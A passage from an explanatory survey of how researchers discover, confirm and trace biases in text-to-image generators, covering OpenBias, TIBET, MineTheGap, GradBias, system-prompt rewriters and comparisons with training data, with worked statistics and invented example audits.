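4. For each remaining bias, the image generator produces ten images for each of 100 randomly chosen captions.
5. A VQA model, LLaVA-1.5, answers the question for each image by choosing one of the classes or "unknown".
6. The entropy score described earlier turns the answers into a severity between 0 and 1, leaving out the unknowns.

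Besides the yellow trains, this approach found that Stable Diffusion XL tends to draw laptops with an Apple logo, horses as quarter horses, and people in formal clothes. It also found biases about people that a list of adult occupations would miss. Given a caption about a small child hurrying towards a bus on a dirt road, the model drew a Black child, which D'Incà and colleagues interpreted as a link between race and poverty.

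One check compared the VQA model's answers with those of the face classifier FairFace on images from Stable Diffusion XL. The two agreed on gender for 92.8% of images, on age for 72.3% and on race for only 55.9%. FairFace also makes mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong, but the race results deserve little trust.

The paper's supplement adds a comparison based on photographs of 827 people who had stated their own gender and ethnicity. D'Incà and colleagues grouped CLIP's numerical codes for these photographs by the stated identities and gave each generated face the label of the nearest group. The VQA model agreed with those labels on gender for 97.9% of images and on race for 77.6%. The labels still come from a classifier that goes by appearance, because a generated face has no identity to state, although the researchers describe this as a test with self-identified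 attributes.

In a study with 55 participants and 15 kinds of bias, people looked at ten images for a caption, picked the majority class and rated the strength of the bias. Their choice of class, which gives the direction of the bias, matched OpenBias's in 67% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be near-ties, where a single image decides the majority. The strength ratings differed from OpenBias's severity scores by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

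Another check compared OpenBias with an earlier study of gender in 36 professions, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means a single gender. The average difference was 0.20, or ten percentage points in the majority gender's share. D'Incà and colleagues call this high alignment, which seems generous because the results for some professions differed widely. OpenBias scored cooks at 0.00, while the earlier study scored them at 0.82, or about 91% one gender. For doctors the scores were 0.23 and 0.78. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this, but an auditor who relied on OpenBias alone would have missed the imbalance the earlier study found among cooks.

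Ranking the discovered biases by severity tends to place questions with many possible answers too high, even if the generator has no preference. With ten images, a perfectly balanced generator would score 0.08 on average by chance if there are two classes, and 0.17 if there are six. Removing the "unknown" answers makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer images to count.

The 30-caption rule filters out noise, but also any bias that arises only in an unusual context. Because OpenBias measures skew rather than association, it can't show whether a particular word in the caption, such as "blond", was related to the result.

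### Comparing a prompt with its counterfactuals

TIBET, by Chinchure and colleagues, also uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to suggest possible biases. It works on any single prompt and measures a bias by comparing sets of images. For each suggested bias, GPT-3.5 writes counterfactual prompts, such as versions of "a philosopher" from different cultures. The image generator makes 48 images for each prompt, and the VQA model MiniGPT-v2 answers the same questions about all of them. Software merges synonyms and counts how often each concept appears in the answers.

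The concept association score (CAS) measures how far two sets of counts overlap:

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

For each concept, w is its count in the images for the original prompt and w′ is its count in the images for one counterfactual. The score is 1 if all the counts match and 0 if the sets have no concept in common. If a bias has K counterfactuals, there are K scores, and the mean absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much they vary:

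MAD = (1/K) · Σ |CASᵢ − average CAS|

TIBET divides this by its value in the most lopsided case, where one score is 1 and the others are 0, so the result lies between 0 and 1. A high value means the original images resemble one counterfactual far more than the rest.

Suppose the only question in the invented audit of hair colour is about gender, and the counterfactual prompts with "woman" and "man" produce images of 200 women and 200 men.

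| Prompt (invented data) | CAS with "woman" | CAS with "man" | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (180 women, 20 men) | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Black hair (90 women, 110 men) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The MAD for blond hair depends on the auditor's other questions, because TIBET pools the answers to all its questions before comparing the counts. Adding three questions with identical answers for every set of images would raise both overlaps and lower the MAD for blond hair from 0.77 to 0.32, without any change to the images. MAD scores are therefore comparable only between prompts with the same questions.

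A MAD near zero can also mean that the original images resemble none of the counterfactuals. If the language model lists four cultures for "a philosopher" and the generator draws a fifth, all four overlaps could be equally low. Looking directly at the concept counts helps here. Given the prompt "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew mostly Greek philosophers. When the prompt specified a Native American philosopher, only "man" and "serious" stayed among the five most common concepts.

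Chinchure and colleagues tested the language model's proposals on 100 prompts. For each prompt, five crowdworkers marked which of ten possible biases might affect the images. Some of the ten came from GPT-3.5, and the rest were drawn at random.

| Biases considered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Societal only | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Precision is the share of the language model's proposals that people also marked, and recall is the share of the biases people marked that the model had proposed. The model rarely proposed biases that people found implausible, but it missed nearly half of those they considered possible. It did much better on familiar societal biases such as gender and age, which an auditor would probably have checked anyway. The true recall could be lower, since people chose from a list of ten and a bias missing from that list could not count as a miss.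 The crowdworkers judged which biases might occur, so the precision of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the proposed biases were present in the images.

To test the measurement, ten people rated the biases in ten sampled images per prompt. The rank correlation between their median ratings and the MAD scores was 0.51. For three-quarters of the prompts with at least three societal biases, TIBET and the raters agreed on the strongest one. A version that used CLIP to compare the images directly, without any questions, had a correlation of only 0.07.

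### Why shared errors do more harm

In another user study of TIBET, Chinchure and colleagues estimated that MiniGPT-v2 gave wrong answers 18% of the time. To see how much this mattered, they added errors at that rate to the answers for 30 prompts and recalculated the scores. The CAS changed by 4.73% and the MAD by 13.11%, so both measures look fairly robust. But the simulated errors were independent of each other, and independent errors largely cancel out.

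As an invented example, suppose a generator draws 100 women and 100 men for "a nurse". If the VQA model mislabels 18% of them at random, it will label about 18 of the women as men and about 18 of the men as women. The totals stay at 100 each, and the MAD stays at zero. But suppose the model makes the same 36 errors only by labeling male nurses as women, because nurses in its training data were mostly women. The count becomes 136 women and 64 men. If the labels for the counterfactual images are right, the MAD rises from zero to 0.32, and a balanced generator appears clearly biased.

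Generating more images would not help, because the same mistake would recur at the same rate. Guessing "male" by default for ambiguous figures, as described earlier, could cause this kind of error.

Several parts of one method can also share the same errors, because language models, captioners and CLIP all learn from large collections of web text and images. If an association is common in that data, the language model may treat it as normal and not propose it as a bias, and the VQA model may rely on it to guess at what isn't visible. Replacing one component with a newer one may not fix this.

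### Searching for prompts that make a model repeat itself

OpenBias and TIBET test prompts that somebody supplies. Two methods from December 2025 search for revealing prompts instead. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and makes altered copies of them for the next:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1, writes 15 short prompts.
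2. The image generator makes 15 images for each prompt, and the language model writes 15 variations of the prompt that spell out different ways to read it.
3. A bias score measures how well the images cover those variations.
4. The software keeps the five most biased prompts. The language model writes two altered versions of each ("a doctor" might become "a nurse") and five new prompts at random.
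5. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, while the software keeps a list of the most biased prompts so far.

To calculate the score, CLIP measures the similarity S between every variation i and every image j. Then

bias score = ½ · (Q{maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ} + Q{maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ}) / average S

where Q picks the fourth smallest of 15 values. For the left-hand term, the software finds the best-matching image for each variation. The term is low if several variations, such as "a photo of a female doctor", have no good match among the images. For the right-hand term, it finds the best-matching variation for each image, and a low value means that several images fit none of the readings. Dividing by the average similarity makes different prompts comparable.

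Lower scores mean more bias. If all 15 images were nearly identical, none could match a variation much better than the others, and the score would be close to 1. The most biased prompts from the search averaged between 1.014 and 1.017, depending on the image model.

Many of the results have nothing to do with social groups. FLUX.1 Schnell kept putting a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. When Cohen and colleagues restricted the search to people, FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists for one prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only white toddlers with light-coloured hair for another. Without that restriction, the gaps most often concerned the setting, and words such as "field" and "forest" recurred in the prompts. An auditor who cares about gender or race would therefore have to narrow the search, making it less open-ended.

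People mostly agreed with the search. Cohen and colleagues showed participants 40 pairs of prompts, one from the search and one written at random, and collected 30 answers for each pair. A majority found the images for the searched prompt less biased in only four pairs. The difference in score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of people who chose each prompt, but the setting for Q was also the one that best fitted these answers, which may have inflated the correlation.

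They also ranked 40 professions by bias and compared the order with how strongly one gender dominates each profession in the United States. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the method of Luccioni and colleagues and 0.64 for OpenBias. With only 40 professions, the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that the new score is better. The variations in this test named only gender and race, so the result is little evidence of how well the score ranks biases that nobody expected.

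The quality of the search depends on the variations. Of the 15 that Llama wrote for "A photo of a doctor", one mentions a man and one a woman. The rest add places, clothes, instruments or activities. None mentions race or age, so a generator that drew only white doctors would not get a worse score for it. For "A landmark in daylight", the variations include a futuristic cityscape in artificial light. This contradicts the prompt, so a generator could get a worse score for following the prompt correctly.

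OpenBias has the opposite weakness, since it can only measure what fits a question with a fixed set of answers. For a person holding a hot dog with onions, it proposed questions about the person, but the images showed no person whose age or gender it could check. Cohen and colleagues instead found the gap in the settings. When they gave OpenBias 200 prompts from their search, it came up with only 19 kinds of bias.

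### Steering a language model towards biased prompts

The automated prompt search by Plitsis and colleagues looks for one attribute at a time, such as being a man. It discovers phrases that nobody would have thought to test, such as "with intense focus", but it doesn't discover attributes.

At each step, the software extends each of ten unfinished prompts in ten ways, adding one token (a word or part of a word) each time. It scores each of the 100 candidates with the objective given earlier, starting the image network from ten different noise patterns and applying the small classifier to the network's internal activity halfway through the process. It keeps the ten best and repeats, up to 20 tokens. One finished prompt takes about 20,000 runs of the network, or 2.4 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor. Because the classifier needs the network's internal activity, outsiders can't use this method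 on a commercial service that returns only images, whereas MineTheGap needs only the images.

Plitsis and colleagues then generated ten new images for every finished prompt and labelled them with a separate classifier. For comparison, they used prompts that the same language model wrote without steering, and prompts it wrote when told to favour one gender subtly while appearing neutral.

| Image model | Gender sought | No steering | Told to be biased | Search, best setting |
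|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Men | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Women | 27% | 46% | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Men | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Women | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| Flux | Men | 55% | 81% | 68% |
| Flux | Women | 42% | 68% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Men | 51% | 79% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Women | 31% | 47% | 36% |

The search did best on the two older models, especially for women, where ordinary stereotypes were of limited help to the language model. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, telling the language model to be biased worked better. Limited computing power may explain this, since the search used one noise pattern instead of ten on these slower models. Until someone runs the full search, an auditor of a newer model has good reason to try the plain instruction first, because it takes very little computation and doesn't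 require access to the image model's network.

The search can be most useful on models that seem fair. Other researchers had fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for balance, and it produced 49% men on a list of prompts compiled by people. The search found prompts on which it averaged 76% men.

Stronger steering also produces more prompts that reveal gender. Plitsis and colleagues removed these before generating the images. For the Stable Diffusion XL result of 83% women, they removed 36% of the prompts. Some probably got through, since one published prompt describes a person in "an Angela Davis-style beret", which names a woman. The classifier that labelled the new images had also learned gender from CelebA, so the risk described earlier for blond men applies here too.

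The successful prompts contain mostly new words. "Screens", "saxophone" and "thoughtful" were associated with men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" with women. Each could be tested in a controlled comparison. Word counts can't show which word in a prompt mattered, because a prompt with "saxophone" also mentions a musician, a stage and dim light.

### A test with planted biases

To find out what a method misses, researchers need to know which biases a model has. In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) planted biases by fine-tuning image models so that certain combinations of words would trigger an unrelated detail. For example, a prompt about a president writing produced a bald man. They made 17 such models, with details that included gender, race, fedoras, spiky hair and sleeve tattoos.

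Their detector is the first stage of a framework that also removes the biases. It gives a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a few images and their prompt, and the model lists the details that appear unusually often. With ten images, the detector found 91.6% of the planted biases on average, against 31.1% for OpenBias. With five images it found 78.6%, and with three it found 68.1%.

The benchmark favours AutoDebias in several ways. Human annotators selected images that clearly showed the planted detail, so the detector was not tested on weak or patchy biases. Cai and colleagues ran AutoDebias on several overlapping groups of images and kept the highest result. Another version of Gemini judged whether each method had succeeded. OpenBias was designed to find biases that a language model can predict from the caption, and most of the planted details, such as a bandana on a doctor, can't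 be predicted that way.

The averaging, on the other hand, favours OpenBias. It has no score in three of the five categories, and its 31.1% is the mean of the other two, general biases (46.6%) and headwear (15.6%). AutoDebias averages about 97% in those two categories. If the missing scores counted as zero, OpenBias's average would drop to 12.4%.

The comparison is good evidence that a model given the images can name details that a text-only model will miss, but it is poor evidence about ordinary biases, because many are milder than the planted ones, which appeared in almost nine out of ten images from the altered models. AutoDebias is also designed to pass a bias on for correction only if the detail's share exceeds the expected share by more than 60 percentage points. If the expected share of women is 50%, a generator that drew only women would exceed it by 50 points, so this bias would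 not be passed on.

### Confirming a candidate on fresh images

Searching many prompts produces false alarms, just as testing many attributes does. Suppose each of 100 prompts is equally likely to produce a woman or a man. If an auditor generates ten images for each prompt, the chance that at least one prompt yields nine or ten women is about two in three.

The results of Plitsis and colleagues show that ten images per prompt are often too few to establish a correlation. They list "a violinist in a quiet, sunlit studio" both among the prompts that favour women and among the balanced ones. The prompt's figures, 56% women and 44% men, fit five women and four men in nine usable images, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 81% for the share of women. Two other prompts describe the same medical professional in the same hospital and lab coat, one with a stethoscope and the other with a clipboard.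 Men appear in 67% of the stethoscope images and 30% of the clipboard images. If those figures stand for 6 men in 9 images and 3 in 10, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the model links clipboards with women.

A proper test of that candidate would go like this:

1. Write down the claim before generating anything: which phrase, which attribute, which direction, and what result would count as confirmation. Here the claim is that "clipboard" produces fewer men than "stethoscope".
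2. Choose comparison prompts that differ only in the suspected phrase. The two hospital prompts already do.
3. Add several wordings that played no part in the search.
4. Decide on the number of images. If the true shares were 60% and 40%, about 95 images per prompt would detect the difference four times out of five. It is wise to plan for a smaller gap than the one the search found.
5. Generate new images from seeds that the search did not use, with the same seeds for both prompts, and leave the earlier images out of the count.
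6. Label the images with a different tool from the one that found the candidate, and have people check a sample without seeing the prompts. "Unclear" should be one of the options.
7. Calculate the difference with its interval, treating each wording as a unit. If several candidates are up for confirmation, correct for the number of tests.

Using a different labelling method matters as much as generating new images. New seeds rule out correlations that arose by chance, but if a VQA model treats a clipboard as a sign that the person is a woman, it will do the same in the new images.

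Suppose the test, with 200 usable images per prompt, finds 104 men with a stethoscope and 92 with a clipboard (these counts are invented). The gap is now 6 percentage points, down from 37. Even without allowing for differences between wordings, its 95% interval runs from 4 points in the opposite direction to 16 points in the expected one. The auditor would have to report the link as unconfirmed. A small effect might still exist, and ruling it out would take many more images.

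## Tracing a correlation to a word or to the training data

Once an auditor has confirmed a correlation on new images, they can look for its source. The source may be one word in the prompt, a combination of words, text that a language model added to the prompt before the image was generated, or the training data. A correlation can have more than one of these sources. For example, the word "blond" may make images more likely to show women because the training captions paired it with women.

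### Swapping one word

The basic experiment is to change one word of the prompt, keep the same seeds and compare the images. In the invented audit of hair colour, replacing "black" with "blond" raised women's share from 45% to 90%. Because the seeds match, the auditor can also see which images changed. If 95 of the 200 seeds switch from a man to a woman and 5 switch the other way, the number of women rises by 90, as in the table.

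The size of the effect depends on the replacement. Blond is 45 points above black, 35 above brown and 60 above grey. Deleting the word avoids the choice of replacement but often makes the sentence ungrammatical. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, point out that "a respected doctor at the hospital" becomes "a respected at the hospital". They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to supply replacements such as "physician" and "surgeon". They then generated one image from each altered prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to label gender.

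| Word replaced | Women in the images | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | |
| "doctor" | 53.3% | +37.3 points |
| "respected" | 26.7% | +10.7 |
| "at" | 20.0% | +4.0 |
| "the" | 20.0% | +4.0 |
| "a" | 13.3% | −2.7 |
| "hospital" | 0% | −16.0 |

The word "doctor" clearly makes men more common, but the other rows are much less certain. Every share for an altered prompt is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 images per word. With 15 images, the 95% interval runs from 11% to 52% for "respected" and from 0% to 20% for "hospital", and both ranges include the original prompt's 16%. One of BERT's replacements for "respected" was also "female", which would raise women's share regardless of any effect from "respected" itself.

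The gender labels are another source of doubt. Lin and colleagues compared CLIP with DeepFace on 140 people from images like these. Their published error rates imply that CLIP labelled about 33 of the people as women and DeepFace only 13, a gap of 14 percentage points.

### When no single word seems to matter

Replacing one word at a time can fail to trace a correlation to any word. Stable Diffusion drew only men for "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", and still drew only men no matter which word was replaced, so every word scored zero.

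Lin and colleagues get around this with a score based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit among players by looking at what each adds to every possible team. Here the players are words:

influence of word i = Σ [P_S(g) − P_{S∪{i}}(g)] / C(k − 1, |S|)

S is a set of other words that BERT has replaced, and P_S(g) is the share of images showing group g after those replacements. The difference in brackets is the change in that share when BERT also replaces word i. C(k − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size in a prompt of k words, so dividing by it gives an average for each size. A positive score means the word makes group g more common.

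When S is empty, this is the simple one-word test. Allowing S to contain one word as well gave non-zero scores for the CEO prompt, with the largest for "ceo" and "company". Such a score is the sum of two averages, so it isn't a change in percentage points and can't be compared with a score from the simple test. The number of sets of replacements also grows quickly as larger combinations are included. A seven-word prompt needs 7 sets for single words, 28 for single words and pairs, and 127 for every combination.

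Lin and colleagues also scored 150 prompts of the form "a confident doctor at the mall". On average, "nurse", "caring", "sensitive" and "salon" shifted the images towards women, while "doctor", "scientist", "confident" and "rational" shifted them towards men.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Generating a new batch of images for each word is slow. The team behind OpenBias, D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *GradBias*, instead estimate every word's influence from images of the original prompt:

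1. Generate an image and ask a VQA model or CLIP a question about it, such as whether the chef is male or female.
2. Take the most probable answer and calculate the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the labeller is confident in that answer.
3. Work backwards through the labeller and the image generator to find how much the loss would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
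4. Ignore the sign of the gradient, combine the values for words that the software split into several tokens, and average over the steps of image generation.

The word with the largest result should have the most influence. Because the method drops the sign of the result, it doesn't show whether "chef" favours men or women. Like the automated prompt search, it requires access to the network's internals.

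To build a test with known answers, D'Incà and colleagues took 391 captions covering 11 kinds of bias. They deleted one word at a time, generated ten images for each version, and counted the word whose deletion had the biggest effect as the correct answer. They excluded words such as "a" and "the", and words that describe the attribute itself, such as "person" when the question is about gender.

| Image model | Random word | Best rival method | GradBias |
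|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.4% | 39.1% | 48.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 37.5% | 41.4% | 44.3% |

The methods compared with GradBias included language models prompted to say whether each word influences the bias, and a visual question answering (VQA) model given the same question along with the images. GradBias identified the most influential word more often than all of them, but it was still wrong more than half the time. On Stable Diffusion XL, its lead over the next-best method is small enough that it could be due to chance.

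The answer key is also noisy, because it compares only ten images before a deletion with ten after. Women's share can easily shift by 20 points by chance, even when the deleted word has no effect. A perfect method would often disagree with that key, so the true accuracy of GradBias may be higher than these figures suggest. GradBias worked almost as well from one image as from ten (48.5% against 48.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5), which makes it a quick way to choose words for a proper swap test.

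D'Incà and colleagues then replaced some of the words that GradBias ranked first in prompts for Stable Diffusion XL. Changing "chef" to "person" in a kitchen scene turned mostly men into mostly women. Replacing the computer on a man's desk with a radio made the man look older. A child on a court had darker skin when the sport changed from tennis to basketball, and "a young child" eating was shown as a girl when "young" was changed to "beautiful". Word changes also affected objects, with passenger trains appearing in many colours and cargo trains mostly in yellow.

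These examples are hand-picked pictures without counts, and each swap tests two words at once: the one removed and the one added. The girl may have appeared because "beautiful" suggests girls, not because "young" suggests boys. Replacing "young" with several other words, one at a time, would separate these explanations.

### Words that act together

Describing an object in a prompt can change the gender of the person shown wearing it. In *How Bias Binds* (AAAI 2026), Li, Chang and Chen studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat" on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also name blond hair as an attribute that may have this effect, though their detailed results are for accessories and hat colours.

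In one set of tests, the phrase "wearing a scarf" raised the bias score for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while "carrying a briefcase" lowered the score for jobs associated with women, such as secretary. The effect of a hat's colour depended on the job. Black hats raised the score for designers, and blue hats raised it for physicians, perhaps because of surgical caps. Green hats raised it for assistants but lowered it for farmers and guards.

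An accessory doesn't add bias in general, since the average across professions was 0.69 both with and without one. Some jobs became more skewed and others less. Bias fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for secretaries.

To see which words carried the association, Li and colleagues altered the encoded prompt instead of its wording. If c is the list of numbers for a token and s the list for "woman", they removed the part of c that points in the same direction as s:

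c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) · s

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. After this change, which Li and colleagues call decoupling, the inner product of c* and s is zero, so the altered token no longer points towards "woman".

For the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", decoupling either "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced an image of a man. Decoupling just one word, "assistant", "pink" or "hat", did not. Li and colleagues suggest that information about a noun spreads to neighbouring tokens, so even the article before it can preserve the association. When they decoupled both phrases, the image showed a hat and no person, presumably because the direction for "woman" also contains much of what makes the model draw a person.

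These are example images rather than counts, but like the CEO prompt, they show that tests of single words can miss an association spread over several words. An auditor of hair colour could test each colour with a few jobs. Suppose blond hair raises women's share from 45% to 90% for "a person" and from 5% to 20% for "a mechanic" (the mechanic figures are invented too). The effect is 45 percentage points for "a person" and 15 for "a mechanic", so a single figure for "blond" would not describe either accurately.

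### When the gender word changes the scene

The experiment also works in reverse, by changing the gender and checking what else changes. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* took captions containing "person" and made copies with "woman" and "man" in its place. It then generated images for all three versions with the same seed, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. One of its four caption collections supplied 51,219 such triplets.

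The images for neutral prompts looked more like those for "man" than those for "woman" in every collection and on every model. For one set of captions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, their average CLIP similarity was 0.808 with the "man" images and 0.794 with the "woman" images. The encoded neutral prompts were already closer to the "man" prompts (0.931) than to the "woman" prompts (0.909), and the researchers conclude that the bias starts in the text encoder.

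That conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm from similarities alone. In the two later models, the similarities between encoded prompts differed by only 0.002 (0.982 against 0.980), yet the images differed about as much as before. A similarity also doesn't measure how many neutral prompts produced men.

To compare objects, the researchers ran detection software over the images and gave each object a score:

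score = count with "man" / (count with "man" + count with "woman")

The full formula adjusts for unequal numbers of prompts. A score of 1 means the object appeared only with "man", and 0 means it appeared only with "woman". On Stable Diffusion 2.0, bow ties unsurprisingly scored 1 and veils 0. But "baseball team" scored 0.91, "salad" 0.22 and "family" 0.11, although the paired prompts differed only in the gender word.

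Most of the difference lay in objects that the prompt didn't mention. If a prompt asks for a picnic in a park, for example, the model adds the basket and the grass. Such additions varied significantly with gender in all the collections, while objects named in the prompt mostly did not. Some scores are unreliable because, for one collection, the researchers kept objects that appeared as few as five times. All five would appear with the same gender by chance one time in sixteen.

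According to *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produces white women with blond hair, although it mentions neither race nor hair. An auditor who finds that "blond" produces women should therefore also test whether "woman" produces more blond hair than "man" does.

Newer research looks for where the image network sets unstated attributes. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) locates this mainly in the self-attention layers, where parts of the image exchange information. Changing those layers reduced gender, age and race bias, which is stronger evidence of their role than a similarity. In diffusion transformers, the design behind many recent generators, *FairFlow* (2026) finds that image regions draw most strongly on a biased word in certain middle layers, and that late layers spread the result over the whole picture.

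### Words the user never typed

All these tests depend on the image network receiving the auditor's words. If a language model first rewrites "a blond person" as "a young woman with long blond hair", the gender is set before the image network runs. Other systems use a language model as the text encoder and steer it with a system prompt, without writing out a new prompt.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* compares four models that use a language model in this way with four that don't, using ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. The first group had higher bias scores at every level of prompt detail. The comparison can't isolate the language model's effect, because the two groups also differ in their image networks and training data.

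Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test. The researchers had the language models put into words what they had encoded for neutral prompts, and the text often contained gendered terms. Without the system prompt, the text contained far fewer of these terms, but the images hardly changed. The scores below run from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single category.

| Model | Measure | With system prompt | Without |
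|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Gender | 0.925 | 0.917 |
| Qwen-Image | Average of four attributes | 0.902 | 0.890 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gender | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| SANA 1.5 | Average of four attributes | 0.876 | 0.867 |

The researchers conclude that system prompts pass bias on to the images, but by these figures the default prompts contribute very little. They also report that the written-out text and the images agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. Chance could produce that figure. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the images showed men, they would agree on gender 68% of the time even if they were unrelated.

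Prompts that a language model had expanded into long descriptions scored higher for bias than short prompts. Part of the difference may be a side effect of the added detail. Qwen-Image's images for the long prompts were more alike in general, and less variety of any kind raises the score.

An auditor can separate the rewriter's share from the image model's if the system allows rewriting to be turned off and reveals the rewritten text:

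1. Turn rewriting off and generate images from the user's prompt.
2. Turn it on and save a new rewrite for every image, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.
3. Copy the saved rewrites, replace words such as "woman" and "her" with neutral ones, and generate images from the copies without further rewriting.
4. Use the same seeds throughout and compare the shares.

Suppose the 90% for blond hair in the invented audit came from a service with a rewriter, and these tests gave the following counts.

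| Text sent to the image model (invented data) | Women |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Rewrites without their gender words | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Rewrites as written | 180 of 200 (90%) |

The image model alone produces 70% women. The rewriter adds 20 percentage points, 12 from gender words and 8 from other details, such as clothes or a setting. The 20-point increase is well beyond chance, but the 95% interval for the 8 points from other details runs from about −1 to 17. The split also applies only to this pairing of rewriter and image model, because another image model might respond differently to the same rewrites.

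When a language model only encodes the prompt without rewriting it, the auditor can compare images generated with the default system prompt and with none, using the same seeds. If a commercial service hides its rewrites and doesn't let users turn them off, an outsider can measure the whole system but can't tell how much of a correlation comes from the rewrites and how much from the image model.

### Comparing the images with the training data

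Researchers have often found that image models exaggerate the imbalances in their training data, although a model trained to imitate its data should only reproduce them. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar studied this exaggeration in Stable Diffusion, whose training data, a collection of web images called LAION, could be searched.

They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". For the training data, they took 500 random images per occupation whose captions contained the word. CLIP labelled gender in both sets. Their formula for amplification is

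A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. In their example of engineers, women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. If T were 60 and G were 40, A would be zero despite the change of direction, so they excluded occupations that switched sides.

On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the gender imbalance by 12.57 points. But the prompts stated no gender, while about 60% of the training captions did, more often when the person's gender was unexpected for the occupation. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest. The 10% figure is the fair comparison for prompts that state no gender, and measured against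 it, the model did not amplify the imbalance for engineers.

The captions also differed from the prompts in meaning. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company or a basketball team, while the image model usually drew the leader of a country. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt. Finally, they removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts.

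| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The figure of 0.68 understates what the model adds when the text leaves gender open, because many of those prompts specified a gender, which the model generated 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 is a better estimate.

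The best matching left 1.11 points of amplification unexplained for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of". Only the second figure was statistically significant. The text encoder may contribute, but OpenAI never published the data it used to train CLIP, so nobody can check.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the same trained model can reduce or amplify a bias depending on the settings used to generate images. The researchers generated portraits of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, varying only the number of sampling steps, from 6 to 250. Men made up 94.9% to 98.7% of the portraits, and their share tended to rise with the number of steps. In a smaller model trained on faces whose age and gender were correlated, the images could be less biased than the training data at a low guidance scale and more biased at a high one.

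A study of hair colour would need the same matching. Suppose a search of the training data finds 1,000 captions that mention blond hair.

| Captions mentioning blond hair (invented data) | Images | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a gender word | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| Without a gender word | 400 | 352 (88%) |
| All | 1,000 | 772 (77.2%) |

If 90% of the generated images show women, the amplification is 40 − 27.2 = 12.8 points compared with all the captions, but 40 − 38 = 2 points compared with captions that leave gender open. The 95% interval for the generated images runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, which includes the 88% for those captions, so there would be no good evidence that the model had amplified anything. Nam and colleagues' small gap for blond celebrities doesn't have this problem, because their GAN received the same two labels in training and testing.

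The auditor would also have to decide whether the noun "blonde" in a caption counts as a gender word. A text search will miss the many photographs of blond people whose captions don't mention hair.

Even a close match wouldn't prove that the model learned the link from those captions. To test that, someone would have to train copies of the model on data with different shares of blond men and see whether the generated images changed to match. That is practical for a small model trained on faces, but far too expensive for most auditors to do with a full text-to-image system.

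## What audits of image generators have found

Published audits leave little doubt that image generators have strong defaults for people's gender, race and looks. The audits' results differ on which gender is the default and whether newer models are better. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models, and some from the prompts or the software that labelled the images.

### Attractive faces that nobody asked for

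*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) measures how attractive the people in generated images are. The researchers sent the same prompts, none of which mentioned looks, to 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, producing 51,300 images. Most prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national terms with a sex and a job, such as a Nigerian female lawyer, and the rest left out at least one of these.

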